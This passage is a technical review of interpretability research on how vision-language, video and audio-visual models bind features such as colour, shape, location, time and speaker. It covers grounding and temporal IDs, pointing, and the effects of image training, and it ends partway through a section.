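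These measurements are only weak evidence for an identifier, because the comparison changes the image, the prompt and the format of the answer all at once. A model that writes its answer row by row might attend more to the current row for that reason alone. The averages also include only objects that the model described correctly.

### Moving objects between labelled rows

The activation swaps are a better test. Hasani and colleagues generated 100 images with four rows, each containing one symbol and one object, and shuffled the symbols in every image. They then swapped the activations of two objects between a source image and a target image in all layers.

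For example, the target image has a red square beside & and a blue circle beside @. The source image has a green triangle beside & and a yellow star beside @. The experimenters copy the star's activations into the square's place, beside &, and the triangle's into the circle's place, beside @. They leave the symbols' tokens unchanged and ask the model what is in row @.

| What the model uses to answer | Predicted answer |
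|---|---|
| The symbol now beside the object | triangle |
| The symbol that was beside the object in the source image | star |
| Features of the object stored at the symbol's own tokens | circle |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the equivalent of "star" 98 percent of the time and the equivalent of "triangle" 2 percent of the time. Moving an object's activations therefore moves its assigned symbol too, even when a different symbol is visible next to it. The effect was weaker in two other models but still well above chance, which is 25 percent for shape and 12.5 percent for colour. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers matched the transferred symbol in 93 percent of shape questions and 73 percent of colour questions, and InternVL3.5-8B's did so in 75 and 82 percent, respectively.

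The copied activations also contain the objects' locations in the source image, which could explain only some of these answers. If @ is in the third row of both images, the model could match a star to @ using only the copied location "third row". The symbols' order is random, so this should happen in only about a quarter of the pairs, far too few to explain a rate of 98 percent.

However, the swap moves the object's features and its identifier together, so it does not show that the identifier is a separate vector. A mean intervention could test this by adding the difference between the vectors for & and @ to the square and subtracting it from the circle. If grounding IDs are additive, the model should then output @ as the square's row.

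### An abstract identifier or a copied symbol

The 98 percent result rules out the explanation that the model finds the symbol when it processes the question and then attends to whatever is next to it. Attention to a nearby symbol could still explain how the object first gets its identifier, if earlier layers copy information from the symbol to the object. It is still unclear whether that identifier is an arbitrary index, like the numbers in Feng and Steinhardt's account, or a representation of the symbol itself.

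To find out, Hasani and colleagues repeated the swap with a target image that had the symbols !, %, × and + instead. They asked about row &, which did not exist in that image, and told the model to answer "none" if there was no such row. In cases where the model had correctly answered "none" before the swap, it named the object from the source image's & row 86 percent of the time afterward.

The target image showed no &, so the model could not have found the object through a nearby symbol. An arbitrary index would not be enough either, because nothing in the target image connects & with, say, index 2. The object's activations must therefore contain information about which symbol was beside it.

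Other results support this reading. The difference between the activations of objects in rows & and # points in a similar direction to the difference between the activations of the two symbols. Hasani and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into scores for possible output words. In marked images, the scores for image tokens all along a row favoured that row's symbol, even at some distance from the symbol.

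They compare this with the lexical route that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in text, in which a model finds a group by one of the words in it. A grounding ID is abstract in that it does not depend on the object's colour or shape, but it does depend on the symbol. It works much like an extra attribute, as if the red square were a red square marked "&". The model may also assign an arbitrary index, but these results can be explained without one.

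### Effects on accuracy and hallucination

The table shows how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed the objects in images with 20 shapes. Precision is the share of listed objects that are in the image, recall is the share of the image's objects that the model listed, and F1 combines the two.

| Marking | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Symbols and rows in the prompt only | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
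| Symbols and lines in the image only | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Numbers and lines | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Numbers at the right end of the row, and lines | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| A box around each object | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Symbols on the objects | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Matching symbols in the image and the prompt worked best, as the grounding ID account predicts. But some of the gain probably has little to do with binding. In one published example, the model wrote "blue circle" five times when it described the unmarked image. An answer format with four short rows could prevent such repetition even if the model bound features no better.

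The poor result for symbols on individual objects is harder to explain. If the symbols helped mainly by giving objects distinct identifiers, marking each object should have worked at least as well as marking rows. The symbols may have obscured the small shapes. If they did not, much of the benefit may come from dividing the scene into parts and giving the model an order in which to describe them.

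Moving the row numbers from the left to the right also reduced F1. This may be because the language model does some of the copying. Its tokens receive information only from earlier ones, and a label on the right comes after most of the objects beside it. Another possible explanation is that models saw more labels on the left in training.

The symbols also improved on numbered rows in the two tasks that Izadi and colleagues had used:

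| Model and task | Unmarked | Numbered rows | Matching symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counting | 29.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o, counting | 10.5% | 26.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual search | 30.0% | 40.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o, visual search | 49.4% | 73.4% | 80.6% |

For photographs, Hasani and colleagues used a grid because horizontal lines were not enough. With the grid, the share of captions for 500 COCO images that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.6 to 41.0 percent in LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4 to 27.2 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 29.2 to 23.2 percent in GPT-4o. This share also fell in InternVL3.5-8B, but the share of all mentioned objects that were absent rose from 6.1 to 8.1 percent.

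The grid also made Qwen2.5-VL-7B overlook more objects. On questions that asked whether an object was present, with the absent objects chosen at random, its accuracy fell from 89.7 to 85.7 percent and its recall from 81 to 73 percent. It tended to miss large objects and objects that crossed a grid line. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 87.3 to 89.2 percent on the same questions. Mentioning a dog that is not in the picture is a different mistake from giving a dog the colour of a cat, so these results are better evidence about the grid's usefulness than about binding.

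### Attention while a model points

Molmo is a family of open vision-language models trained to point. When someone asks Molmo to count the boats in a photograph, it writes each boat's x and y coordinates and then the total. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied why this helps in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*.

One explanation for binding errors is interference between objects that share features. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vectors for single objects correlated more strongly with a code that reuses colours and shapes (0.93) than with a code that has a separate vector for every combination (0.63). When the model searched for a target such as a green T among 50 coloured letters, it gave more attention to letters that shared the target's colour or shape than to letters that shared neither. Attending to one object at a time could reduce this interference.

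To see whether Molmo-7B does so, they calculated the centre of its attention while it wrote each pair of coordinates:

centre = Σ A(p) · p / Σ A(p)

Here p is the location of an image token and A(p) is the attention it receives. The calculation excludes tokens that receive less than 90 percent of the maximum attention. The centre was closest to the written coordinates in layer 19. Molmo's training rewards the correct text but does not specify where the model should attend, so the model learned this correspondence by itself.

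The attention also influences what the model writes. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention map for one point with the map for another, the model became more likely to write the other point's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19, where it came from a small set of heads called search heads. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although that search used only 37 replacements in 13 images. Preventing these heads from attending to the image greatly reduced accuracy, while doing the same to random heads had little effect.

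The replacements also suggest that Molmo tracks the farthest point it has reached in its counting order, not just the last one. Suppose it would normally count five boats in the order 1 to 5. Replacing the map for boat 2 with the map for boat 4 makes the model point to boat 4, continue with boat 5 and never count boats 2 and 3. Replacing the map for boat 4 with the map for boat 2 makes it point to boat 2 again, but it then continues with boat 4, not boat 3.

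In Gandikota and colleagues' list experiments, by contrast, Qwen3-VL-8B could go back to a panel it had skipped. The tasks and training differ, so it is unclear whether Molmo's behavior comes from learning to point.

### Training models to point before they answer

Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point. The model learned to write the coordinates of each object followed by its shape and colour, and to give its answer after the last object. A comparison model learned to give only the answer. Both did well on new images like those in training, so the main question was how they would handle images unlike those in training.

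In the search task, the training images contained at most one target among 50 objects. The test images contained up to 50 targets, in combinations of colour and shape that had not been targets in training. The pointing model remained accurate, but the direct-answer model did not, even though having more targets should make it easier to find one. The test somewhat favours pointing, because the pointing model learned to stop at the first target, so its answers are shorter when there are more targets.

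In the counting task, both models were trained on images with up to 10 objects. On images with 11 to 15 objects, the pointing model still counted well, but the direct-answer model's accuracy fell to 0 percent. The direct-answer model may have failed because none of its training answers was above 10. The pointing model also numbered the objects as it wrote (x1, x2 and so on), so it could get the total by copying the last number.

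Numbering alone does not explain the result. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained another version that wrote the same numbers and descriptions but replaced the coordinates with dots, and it did worse. So did versions that wrote only a row of dots or described each object before giving its coordinates. A longer prompt did not bring the direct-answer model up to the same level either. The model did best when it wrote specific coordinates immediately before each description, which is consistent with it using a location to retrieve features. They report similar trends for Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

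After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended more to the target and much less to the other objects. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors. Their evidence is strongest for synthetic images. In photographs, the pointing model generalised better to larger counts, but both models had difficulty even with counts included in training. The search task tests binding more directly than counting every object, because counting doesn't require a model to match colours with shapes.

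The training answers came from a program that knew where every object was, and such a program would be hard to arrange for a wide range of tasks. *PointRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, with rewards based on checking the model's points against existing boxes, outlines and object labels. This method still needs labelled images, but not written examples of pointing.

### Coordinates in text and locations in activations

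A model can use either a position ID or a pair of coordinates to find an object's features. The position IDs that Assouel and colleagues found in the Qwen models mainly encode an object's place relative to other objects, while Molmo's coordinates give its place in the whole image. Coordinates stay in the text, so later tokens can attend to each pair separately. This may help in crowded scenes, where a model would otherwise have to distinguish many similar locations in its activations. A reader can also check coordinates against the image, whereas finding a position ID requires access to the model's activations.

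A model that points by writing coordinates must learn how numbers correspond to places in the image, and it needs several tokens for each point. In *MolmoPoint*, Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to point by selecting an image token directly. The model matches a query against a key for each image token, much as an attention head does, selects the token with the highest score, and then chooses a more exact place within that token's part of the image. The embedding of the selected token becomes part of the model's next input, so the model can use the location without first turning it into digits. Each point takes three tokens instead of eight.

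Pointing by selection was more accurate than pointing by coordinates. With nearly the same training, selection had an F1 score of 89.2 on the PixMo-Points test, compared with 85.2 for coordinates. On high-resolution screenshots, its accuracy was 60.2 percent, compared with 52.3 percent. When Clark and colleagues divided the screenshots into more crops than in training, selection's accuracy rose slightly to 61.1 percent, whereas the accuracy of models that write coordinates fell below 10 percent. Selection also required fewer examples. It was 20 points ahead with 8,192 training examples, but worse with very few examples because it had to learn new weights from scratch.

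These results measure how accurately a model points, not whether it gives each object the right features. The new model averaged 82.2 percent across 11 image benchmarks and its predecessor 81.7 percent, so better pointing brought little general improvement. To find out whether binding benefits from the digits themselves or only from choosing one place at a time, researchers could train one model to select a token before each description and another to write coordinates instead, then give both the search task with unfamiliar combinations.

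## How training on images changes binding in text

Most vision-language models start out as text-only language models, so training on images could change how they bind words in a text. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues report that after image training, their models relied less on an item's place in the text and more on its content.

### The retrieval task

The main experiments use a small 12-layer transformer, trained from scratch on one task. Each prompt lists coloured shapes, then assigns an item to each shape, then names a colour. For example, the list is "red circle, green triangle, blue star", the assignments are "triangle: item 7, star: item 2, circle: item 5", and the question is "green". To answer "item 7", the model has to connect green to the triangle and the triangle to its item. The pairings are random, so the model cannot learn the answers in advance.

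The training prompts contained at most eight shapes, and the model learned to answer these perfectly. Buzeta and colleagues then tested it on prompts with up to 32 shapes.

### Positional and symbolic binding

Buzeta and colleagues compare positional binding, which uses an item's place in the sequence, with symbolic binding, their name for the lexical route that matches the content of words. They studied how each strategy works by blocking attention between chosen tokens and by training probes on the activations. The table applies their account to the example.

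| Token | Positional strategy | Symbolic strategy |
|---|---|---|
| "triangle" in the list | does not take on the colour | copies "green" from the word before it |
| "triangle" in the assignments | finds the triangle in the list and copies its place, 2 | finds the triangle in the list and copies "green" |
| "item 7" | copies 2 from "triangle" | copies "green" from "triangle" |
| Last token | receives 2, the place of "green" in the list | receives "green" from the question |
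| Match | 2 with 2 | green with green |

Both strategies give the right answer here. Suppose instead that the list has 12 shapes and the green triangle is eleventh. The model needed only eight different place codes in training, so it may give the tenth and eleventh shapes almost the same code and answer with the tenth shape's item. The symbolic strategy still works, because "green" is the same word wherever it appears. Buzeta and colleagues therefore describe positional binding as a shortcut that works only within the training range.

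### From text to images and back to text

The next stage replaced the list with pictures of the coloured shapes but kept the assignments and the question as text. A frozen vision encoder turned the pictures into image tokens. Buzeta and colleagues then trained the model on a mix of 20 percent image prompts and 80 percent text prompts, and finally on text with a larger vocabulary. No prompt at any stage contained more than eight objects.

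Image training also exposes a model to much longer sequences, since one picture can take 196 tokens. Other versions were trained with noise tokens between the pairs to test whether sequence length alone explains the gains. The model could not attend to these tokens, but they moved the pairs further apart. With 100 noise tokens per gap, a list of eight pairs spans more than 700 token positions, while a test prompt with 32 pairs needs only about 160.

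| Training | Average accuracy beyond eight objects | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 |
| Text with noise | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Text, then images, then text | 69.5% | 3.3 |
| The same, with noise added at the end | 83.6% | 2.1 |

Random guessing would be 11 percent accurate with nine objects and 3 percent accurate with 32. Noise improved accuracy by 20 points, so exposure to longer sequences matters. The image-trained model was even more accurate.

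According to the appendix, image training started from the model already trained with noise, not from the text-only model. The relevant baseline is therefore 57.5 percent, and the gain is 12 points rather than 32. That is not large compared with the standard errors of 6.8 and 3.3.

Before and during image training, the model was also trained on an easier task, naming the shape that went with a colour or the colour that went with a shape. This task could itself make the model more likely to match content. A better control would be a model trained through the same stages, including the easier task, with text in place of the pictures.

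### Measuring the strategy

To find out which strategy a model used, Buzeta and colleagues adapted the patching test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had used to separate the routes. They checked whether the patched answer followed the position or the content that the source prompt asked about. They looked at the earliest layer where a patch had a strong effect, because in late layers the activation may already hold the source prompt's answer.

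With text prompts of up to eight objects, the text-only model used positional binding almost exclusively, while the image-trained model mainly used symbolic binding. The model trained with noise still mainly used positional binding, although its accuracy on long prompts had risen by 20 points. Better accuracy on long prompts therefore does not by itself show that a model has changed its strategy.

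### Random starting weights and vision encoders

Buzeta and colleagues trained the text-only model from four sets of random starting weights. They then continued training each of the four resulting models separately with three image encoders: ResNet-152, a convolutional network; ViT-B/16, a transformer trained to classify images; and DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels. One of the 12 runs failed to train, and they left it out of the average accuracy.

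All four text-only models became positional, but position started to control the answer at different layers, such as layer 5 in one model and layer 11 in another. The image-trained models became symbolic with every encoder, but they differed in which feature they matched. Some carried the colour all the way to the item, as in the table above. Others used the colour in the question to find the shape, and then the shape to find the item. The change of strategy is thus more consistent than the gain in accuracy, though all the runs used the same training stages and so share the same possible confound.

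### Why images might have this effect

Buzeta and colleagues suggest that the cause is translation invariance. A red circle is the same wherever it appears in a picture, so a model cannot solve the task by learning fixed positions and has to match content. They did not test this by varying where the shapes appeared. One workshop abstract of *Seeing to Generalize* attributes the effect "in part" to translation invariance, and the ICML abstract adds other properties of the encoders.

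The model could still bind by position by numbering the images, because the paper defines the visual list as a sequence of images with one object in each. Another possible cause of the change is that colour and shape are separate words in a text but occupy the same patches in a picture. Once the model finds the red patches, it has the shape too and does not need an index to link them. Training with every shape at the same place in its image would help to separate this explanation from the effect of varied locations. If varied locations cause the change, the model should then keep binding by position.

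### Language models and their vision-language versions

Buzeta and colleagues first gave three released generations of Qwen language models and their vision-language versions up to 400 statements such as "Mary lives in Paris". When the question named the person, every model averaged more than 93 percent, and the vision-language versions were 0.2 to 1.7 points ahead of the language models. A harder task added statements about who liked which food and asked, for example, where the person who liked oranges lived.

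They then ran the patching test on the same models, using the text tasks of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The ratio in the table is the symbolic effect divided by the positional effect at the layer where patching worked best.

| Generation | Accuracy on the harder task, language model | Accuracy, vision-language version | Ratio, language model | Ratio, vision-language version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | 1.383 | 1.499 |
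| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | 1.819 | 2.463 |

The ratio rose in all three pairs, and a later workshop abstract reports a similar change in InternLM 3. But all the text-only models already had ratios above 1, so none resembled the almost purely positional small model. As a share of the two effects combined, the symbolic effect rose from 65 to 71 percent in Qwen3, from 58 to 60 percent in Qwen2 and from 55 to 56 percent in Qwen2.5. Buzeta and colleagues give no error ranges for the ratios. The changes also do not match the gains in accuracy very well. The ratio rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5, but only Qwen2.5 clearly improved on the harder task.

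The large change in Qwen3 may have causes other than training on images. According to 52nlp's *Qwen3 VL技术报告英中对照版* (2025), a bilingual edition of the Qwen3-VL technical report, Qwen3-VL can natively process 256,000 tokens of text or mixed input. Training for such long inputs could improve retrieval from long texts even without images.

The ratios also depend on the task. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of patching test on 22 language models and pooled the results from 29 tasks. In every model that used ordinary rotary embeddings throughout, including Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the positional route had a larger share than either the lexical or the reflexive route. Comparing each pair of models on all 29 tasks would show whether the change Buzeta and colleagues found holds across tasks.

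### A similar change without images

Enouen and Galhotra also found that a change in architecture can make binding less positional. They compared small language models trained with the same settings. The ordinary model used rotary embeddings in every layer. The mixed model used them in only half its layers, which could attend only to nearby tokens. Its other layers had no position embeddings and could attend to the whole text. On a task about objects in boxes, the positional share was 17.6 percent in the ordinary model and 10.0 percent in the mixed model, while the lexical share rose from 56.6 to 68.6 percent. Limiting attention in half the layers while keeping position embeddings in every layer did not have this effect.

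The mixed model was better at some kinds of retrieval and worse at others. When it had to return every value stored under one key in a long text, it scored 80.8 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for the ordinary model. When it had to pick one of four keys that shared two of their four words, it scored 57.4 percent, compared with 84.6 percent for the ordinary model. Matching by content helps find relevant text but is less reliable when several candidates look alike. The gains that Buzeta and colleagues report come from prompts in which every colour and shape has a distinct word, which favours the symbolic strategy.

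### Other effects of image training on text tasks

Training on images does not generally improve a model's performance on text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and finds mixed results, with more evidence of harm than of benefit.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, in shuffled order, and asked how many of each shape the code would draw. The vision-language versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral did well when given the drawing, but no better than the text-only versions when given only the code. The task requires a model to estimate angles as well as work out which lines belong to the same shape, so errors in estimating angles could have hidden an improvement in binding.

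Comparing released models cannot separate the effect of images from that of the additional text and training. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trained models on the same amount of ordinary text, with or without additional image-text data. Average scores on text tasks stayed level with the added data, but the larger models improved at spatial reasoning in text. The captions, rather than the images, might explain some of that improvement.

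Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, removed this confound by giving pairs of models the same text in the same order and replacing one model's image patches with blank padding. The loss on ordinary text differed by at most 0.13 percent. In the largest pair, the model that had seen real images was more consistently ahead on text questions about locating objects, navigation and planning. These results suggest that images can improve some text abilities, but the study did not measure binding. Running the patching test on these pairs would be much better than the Qwen comparison for testing whether images make binding less positional.

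### Place in a text and place in an image

A shift away from positional binding in text is compatible with the position IDs that Assouel and colleagues found in vision-language models, because the two studies measure different kinds of position. Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and a text says "The circle is blue. The square is red." The square is on the left in the image but second in the text. A model can use "left" to retrieve red from the image and the word "square" to retrieve red from the text. Both studies tested Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had position IDs for images and a ratio above 1 for text. Buzeta and colleagues ran their patching tests only on text prompts, so their results do not show how the models bind features in images.

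The word "symbolic" is also confusing because it is used in two senses. Assouel and colleagues use it for position IDs because, like symbols, they can stand for any object, whatever its colour or shape. Buzeta and colleagues use it for matching by colour, shape or another kind of content. A code for "left" is symbolic only in the first sense.

There is still disagreement about why image training would have this effect. Buzeta and colleagues argue that location is of little use for binding in images because an object can appear anywhere. But each object stays in one place within a single image, so its location can link its colour to its shape without having to predict either. A code for "left" can identify a red square in one image and a blue circle in the next because the code is independent of content.

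## Order in time as an identifier in video and audio-visual models

In a video, the time when an object appears can link its features, much as its position does in a still image. If a red square appears in the second frame and a blue circle in the sixth, a code for "second frame" can connect "red" with "square". Kang and colleagues found vectors of this kind, which they call temporal IDs, in LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

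### Temporal IDs on object words

Their first experiment adapts the mirror-image test to time. They ran LLaVA-Video on a video and on the same video with its frames in reverse order, then copied activations from the second run into the first. Copying only the activations at the object words had its main effect in the middle layers, as it had for images. The results were noisier, probably because LLaVA-Video follows instructions about the answer format less well.

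To extract the IDs, Kang and colleagues made eight-frame videos from five pairs of objects in 61 arrangements over time, with every object centred in the frame. They used the same averaging as for spatial IDs, with frames in place of grid cells. The activation of the word "before" was closer to the IDs of early frames than the activation of "after" was. When they used the IDs to edit the activations of object words for ordinary videos, IDs from later frames made "after" more likely and IDs from earlier frames made "before" more likely.

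This evidence is more limited than the evidence for spatial IDs. The steering results come from one model, and Kang and colleagues describe no control with random vectors. Each video also contained only two objects, so an ID could encode "earlier than the other object" instead of a particular frame. *From Vision to Language* (2026) found that two models strongly favoured captions with "before" over captions with "after" when they received no video. That bias cannot explain why the answer changes with the frame an ID comes from, but it makes a correct "before" weak evidence that a model used the video.

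One activation can contain both a temporal ID and a spatial ID. In a small test on LLaVA-Video, Kang and colleagues placed objects in one of eight frames and one of three locations. The resulting IDs formed a grid whose time and space axes were well separated.

In all three models, the IDs of the last frame or frames lay far from those of the other frames. Kang and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this, since many questions about videos, such as "Did the person leave the room?", can be answered from the end of the clip alone.

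### Order without a time code

*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes position embeddings with a time component that follows the actual timing of the frames. LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 have no such component, and their only information about timing is a text description of the video's length and number of frames. Temporal IDs appeared in these two models too, so the IDs do not depend on a dedicated time component.

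Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Causality Matters*. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so tokens in the third frame can draw on the first two frames, while tokens in the first frame can draw on no other frame. The same picture therefore gets a different vector depending on which frames came before it. To compare this source of order with the time code, they reversed each separately in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured the probability of the correct answer to questions about time.

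| Edit | Order of the frames | Time codes | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the time codes | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1.1 to −1.8 points |
| Reverse the frames | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | up to −15.5 points |

In the second edit, every frame keeps its own time code, so the edit should not have affected a model that relied on the codes. Some of the drop may come from the vision encoder, because Qwen2.5-VL merges the eight sampled frames into four before they reach the language model. This merging does not explain the small effect of the first edit, which resembles the result for still images, where mirroring the column numbers inside the language model hardly changed answers about left and right.

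Shi and colleagues blocked attention between groups of tokens and traced the information from frame to frame, into the final frame, and from there to the words of the question. The final frame's tokens also carry a summary of the whole clip, which may be another reason its ID differs from the other frames' IDs.

### From a spoken word to an animal

When a video has sound, a model may have to connect something it can locate only in time with something it can locate in the picture. Jung, Jang and Chung (2026), in *Who Says What*, studied this in four audio-visual models: video-SALMONN2+ (7 billion parameters), two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni (3 and 7 billion) and MiniCPM-o-4.5 (9 billion). Their clips show four animals, one in each quarter of the screen, and each animal says the name of a country. In one clip, the order is as follows:

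| Turn | Word | Animal | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Egypt | rabbit | bottom right |
| Second | Mexico | panda | top left |
| Third | Canada | monkey | bottom left |
| Fourth | Japan | tiger | top right |

The prompt "Japan is said by the" gives the model an anchor attribute, the word "Japan", and asks for a target attribute, the animal. Jung and colleagues propose three stages, which adapt the mechanism that Assouel and colleagues found for images:

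1. At the word "Japan", the model retrieves the turn in which it heard that word: fourth. They call this code a temporal ID, although it marks an utterance, whereas the temporal IDs above mark when an object is visible.
2. At the last token, the model converts "fourth" into the place of whoever was speaking then: top right.
3. It uses that place to retrieve "tiger".

If the prompt names the tiger and asks for its word, the conversion runs the other way, from "top right" to "fourth" to "Japan".

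Using two indices makes sense for these clips. All four animals are on screen throughout, so they differ in position but not in time, while the words come one after another and can be told apart by time. The position embeddings in Qwen2.5-Omni are consistent with this. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) explains that sound tokens advance only along the time axis, while video tokens also have a row and a column. A sound therefore has no place in the picture from which the model could build a position ID. Each step on the time axis represents 40 milliseconds, according to *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

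Converting speaking turns to places is itself a binding problem. Four turns can be matched to four places in 24 ways, and for each clip the model has to identify who was speaking at each moment, for instance from mouth movements.

### Patching the turn, the place and the animal

Similarity analysis over 800 samples showed the expected sequence. At "Japan", the activations encoded the turn in the middle to late layers. At the last token, they encoded the place in late layers and the animal in the deepest ones. Jung and colleagues then patched attention outputs from altered clips into the original run, using 960 samples and windows of a quarter of the model's layers. For the "Japan" question, the tests would look like this:

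| Change in the source clip | Token that receives the patch | Predicted answer | Layers with the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan" and "Egypt" trade turns | "Japan" | rabbit | middle to late |
| The tiger and the rabbit trade places | the last token | rabbit | late |
| A lion replaces the tiger | the last token | lion | deepest |

In the first two source clips the tiger still says "Japan", so a patch that carried the animal itself would change nothing. A patch that carried "first" or "bottom right" would point to the rabbit in the original clip. Each kind of patch had the largest effect at the predicted stage, and the other three models gave broadly similar results. The scores measure shifts in logits, not how often the model's answer changed.

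Jung and colleagues also looked for the same codes in clips with five and six speakers. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer of video-SALMONN2+.

| Speakers and question | Anchor's index, at the anchor | Target's index, at the last token | Anchor's index, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, word to animal | 0.52 (turn) | 0.47 (place) | 0.27 (turn) |
| Five, animal to word | 0.66 (place) | 0.34 (turn) | 0.32 (place) |
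| Six, word to animal | 0.45 (turn) | 0.34 (place) | 0.22 (turn) |
| Six, animal to word | 0.57 (place) | 0.26 (turn) | 0.32 (place) |

Both settings show the conversion from turn to place, but the evidence for the reverse conversion is much weaker. At the last token, the codes for turn and place are almost equally strong with five speakers. With six, the code for the named animal's place is stronger than the code for the turn, which is needed for the answer. Adding background noise to the five-speaker clips made little difference.

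The same order of stages appeared in about 2,000 real clips of two people talking, but the correlations were lower. Jung and colleagues did not patch activations for these clips, so only the animal videos provide causal evidence.

### Priming and elimination

The models could hardly do the task without help, so the patching experiments used a primed prompt that first stated the other three pairs (which animals said "Canada", "Egypt" and "Mexico") and then asked about "Japan". The last column below shows accuracy without priming, after a repair described in the next part.

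| Model | Unprimed | Primed | Primed, without the clip | Unprimed, with the target's index patched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN2+ 7B | 27.0% | 99.2% | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 29.6% | 100.0% | 12.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 28.7% | 99.9% | 12.5% | 45.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.1% | – |

Guessing at random among the four animals would give 25 percent, so three of the models were barely above chance without priming. MiniCPM scored zero, far below chance, which may reflect the form of its answers more than its binding.

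Accuracy collapses without the clip, so priming alone does not reveal the answer. But it allows a shortcut, because once the prompt has named three animals, the model can look for the fourth and ignore the word "Japan". Assouel and colleagues' models used the same shortcut when they selected the one object that the prompt had not described.

Jung and colleagues use the patches at "Japan" to answer a related objection, that the model merely outputs whatever content is left over. Changing the anchor's turn moved the answer towards another animal, which should not have happened if the anchor played no part. The turn therefore has some influence, but elimination could still account for much of the near-perfect accuracy. Priming with only one of the other pairs would leave three candidates and make elimination far less useful.

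### Whether the conversion causes errors

Jung and colleagues compared primed and unprimed runs to find out where the unprimed ones go wrong. The code for the anchor's index was equally clear in both, but the code for the target's index was much weaker without priming. This suggests that the models find the right turn or place and then fail to convert it into the target's index.

They also tried to repair the failure. For each stage, they chose the ten attention heads with the highest patching scores, averaged each head's output over 800 primed runs, and inserted the averages into unprimed runs. This had little effect at the first stage, but at the conversion stage it raised accuracy to between 45 and 51 percent, closing between a quarter and a third of the gap to primed accuracy.

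The gain is hard to interpret precisely. Supplying the correct target index would also correct an earlier mistake, so the result points to the conversion as the source of error only when combined with the evidence that the anchor code is intact. The averages can carry the correct index only if they are computed separately for each place or turn, and the published description does not mention separate averages. A single average over all places would not identify any one of them, so the gain would need another explanation, such as a clearer signal about what kind of word to produce. The remaining gap could come from patching only ten heads, from the final retrieval stage, or from the model no longer being able to use elimination as a shortcut.

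Conversion is therefore a plausible separate source of error, but these experiments do not show how large it is. Clips that cut to each speaker in turn would be a useful comparison, because time then also identifies the visible person and the model needs no conversion. Jung and colleagues did not analyse such clips, though they note that models usually do better on them, but the speaker also tends to fill more of the frame.

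Another way to test the idea is to do the conversion for the model. Jung and colleagues used a separate program to detect who was speaking and drew a red box around that person in each frame, so that the image showed the link between time and place. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score rose from 39.0 to 41.9 percent on one benchmark of conversations, and MiniCPM's rose from 46.1 to 50.0. On another benchmark, AVSpeaker, Qwen's score rose only from 44.9 to 45.6 percent, and boxes around silent people or random regions lowered it slightly. Video-SALMONN2+ gained almost nothing and lost 2.6 points on a third benchmark, perhaps because it had not learned to interpret such marks.

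Briefly training Qwen on 400 synthetic videos with boxes raised its AVSpeaker score to 48.8 percent. Training without boxes raised it to 46.9 percent, so about half the gain did not come from marking the speaker. After training with boxes, the target's index was also clearer at the last token in unprimed runs, as expected if the conversion had improved.

### Errors that need no conversion

Models also confuse speakers when there is no picture. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, played recordings of six people speaking in turn to three audio language models, which described the right speaker on only 6 to 16 percent of trials. The misses included descriptions that matched no speaker as well as mix-ups between speakers. Pushing the attention of 100 heads towards one speaker's stretch of the recording made the models describe that speaker on 91 to 99 percent of trials. This shows that the models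 had the information they needed but failed to select the right stretch of time.

Editing attention heads chosen with a written version of the task on text-only models redirected the audio models in 81 to 95 percent of trials. The audio models may therefore select an utterance with some of the same heads that select a passage in a text. But the edit is imprecise. In the one model where Das measured the source of the attention that the chosen speaker gained, at a strength where steering had levelled off, only 17 percent came from the other speakers. The rest came from the prompt and from an initial token that carries no information about the recording.

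The order signal may also weaken after the model has computed it. Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, compared the last token's activation for a video and its reversed copy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B:

relative difference = ‖h_forward − h_reversed‖ / ‖h_forward‖

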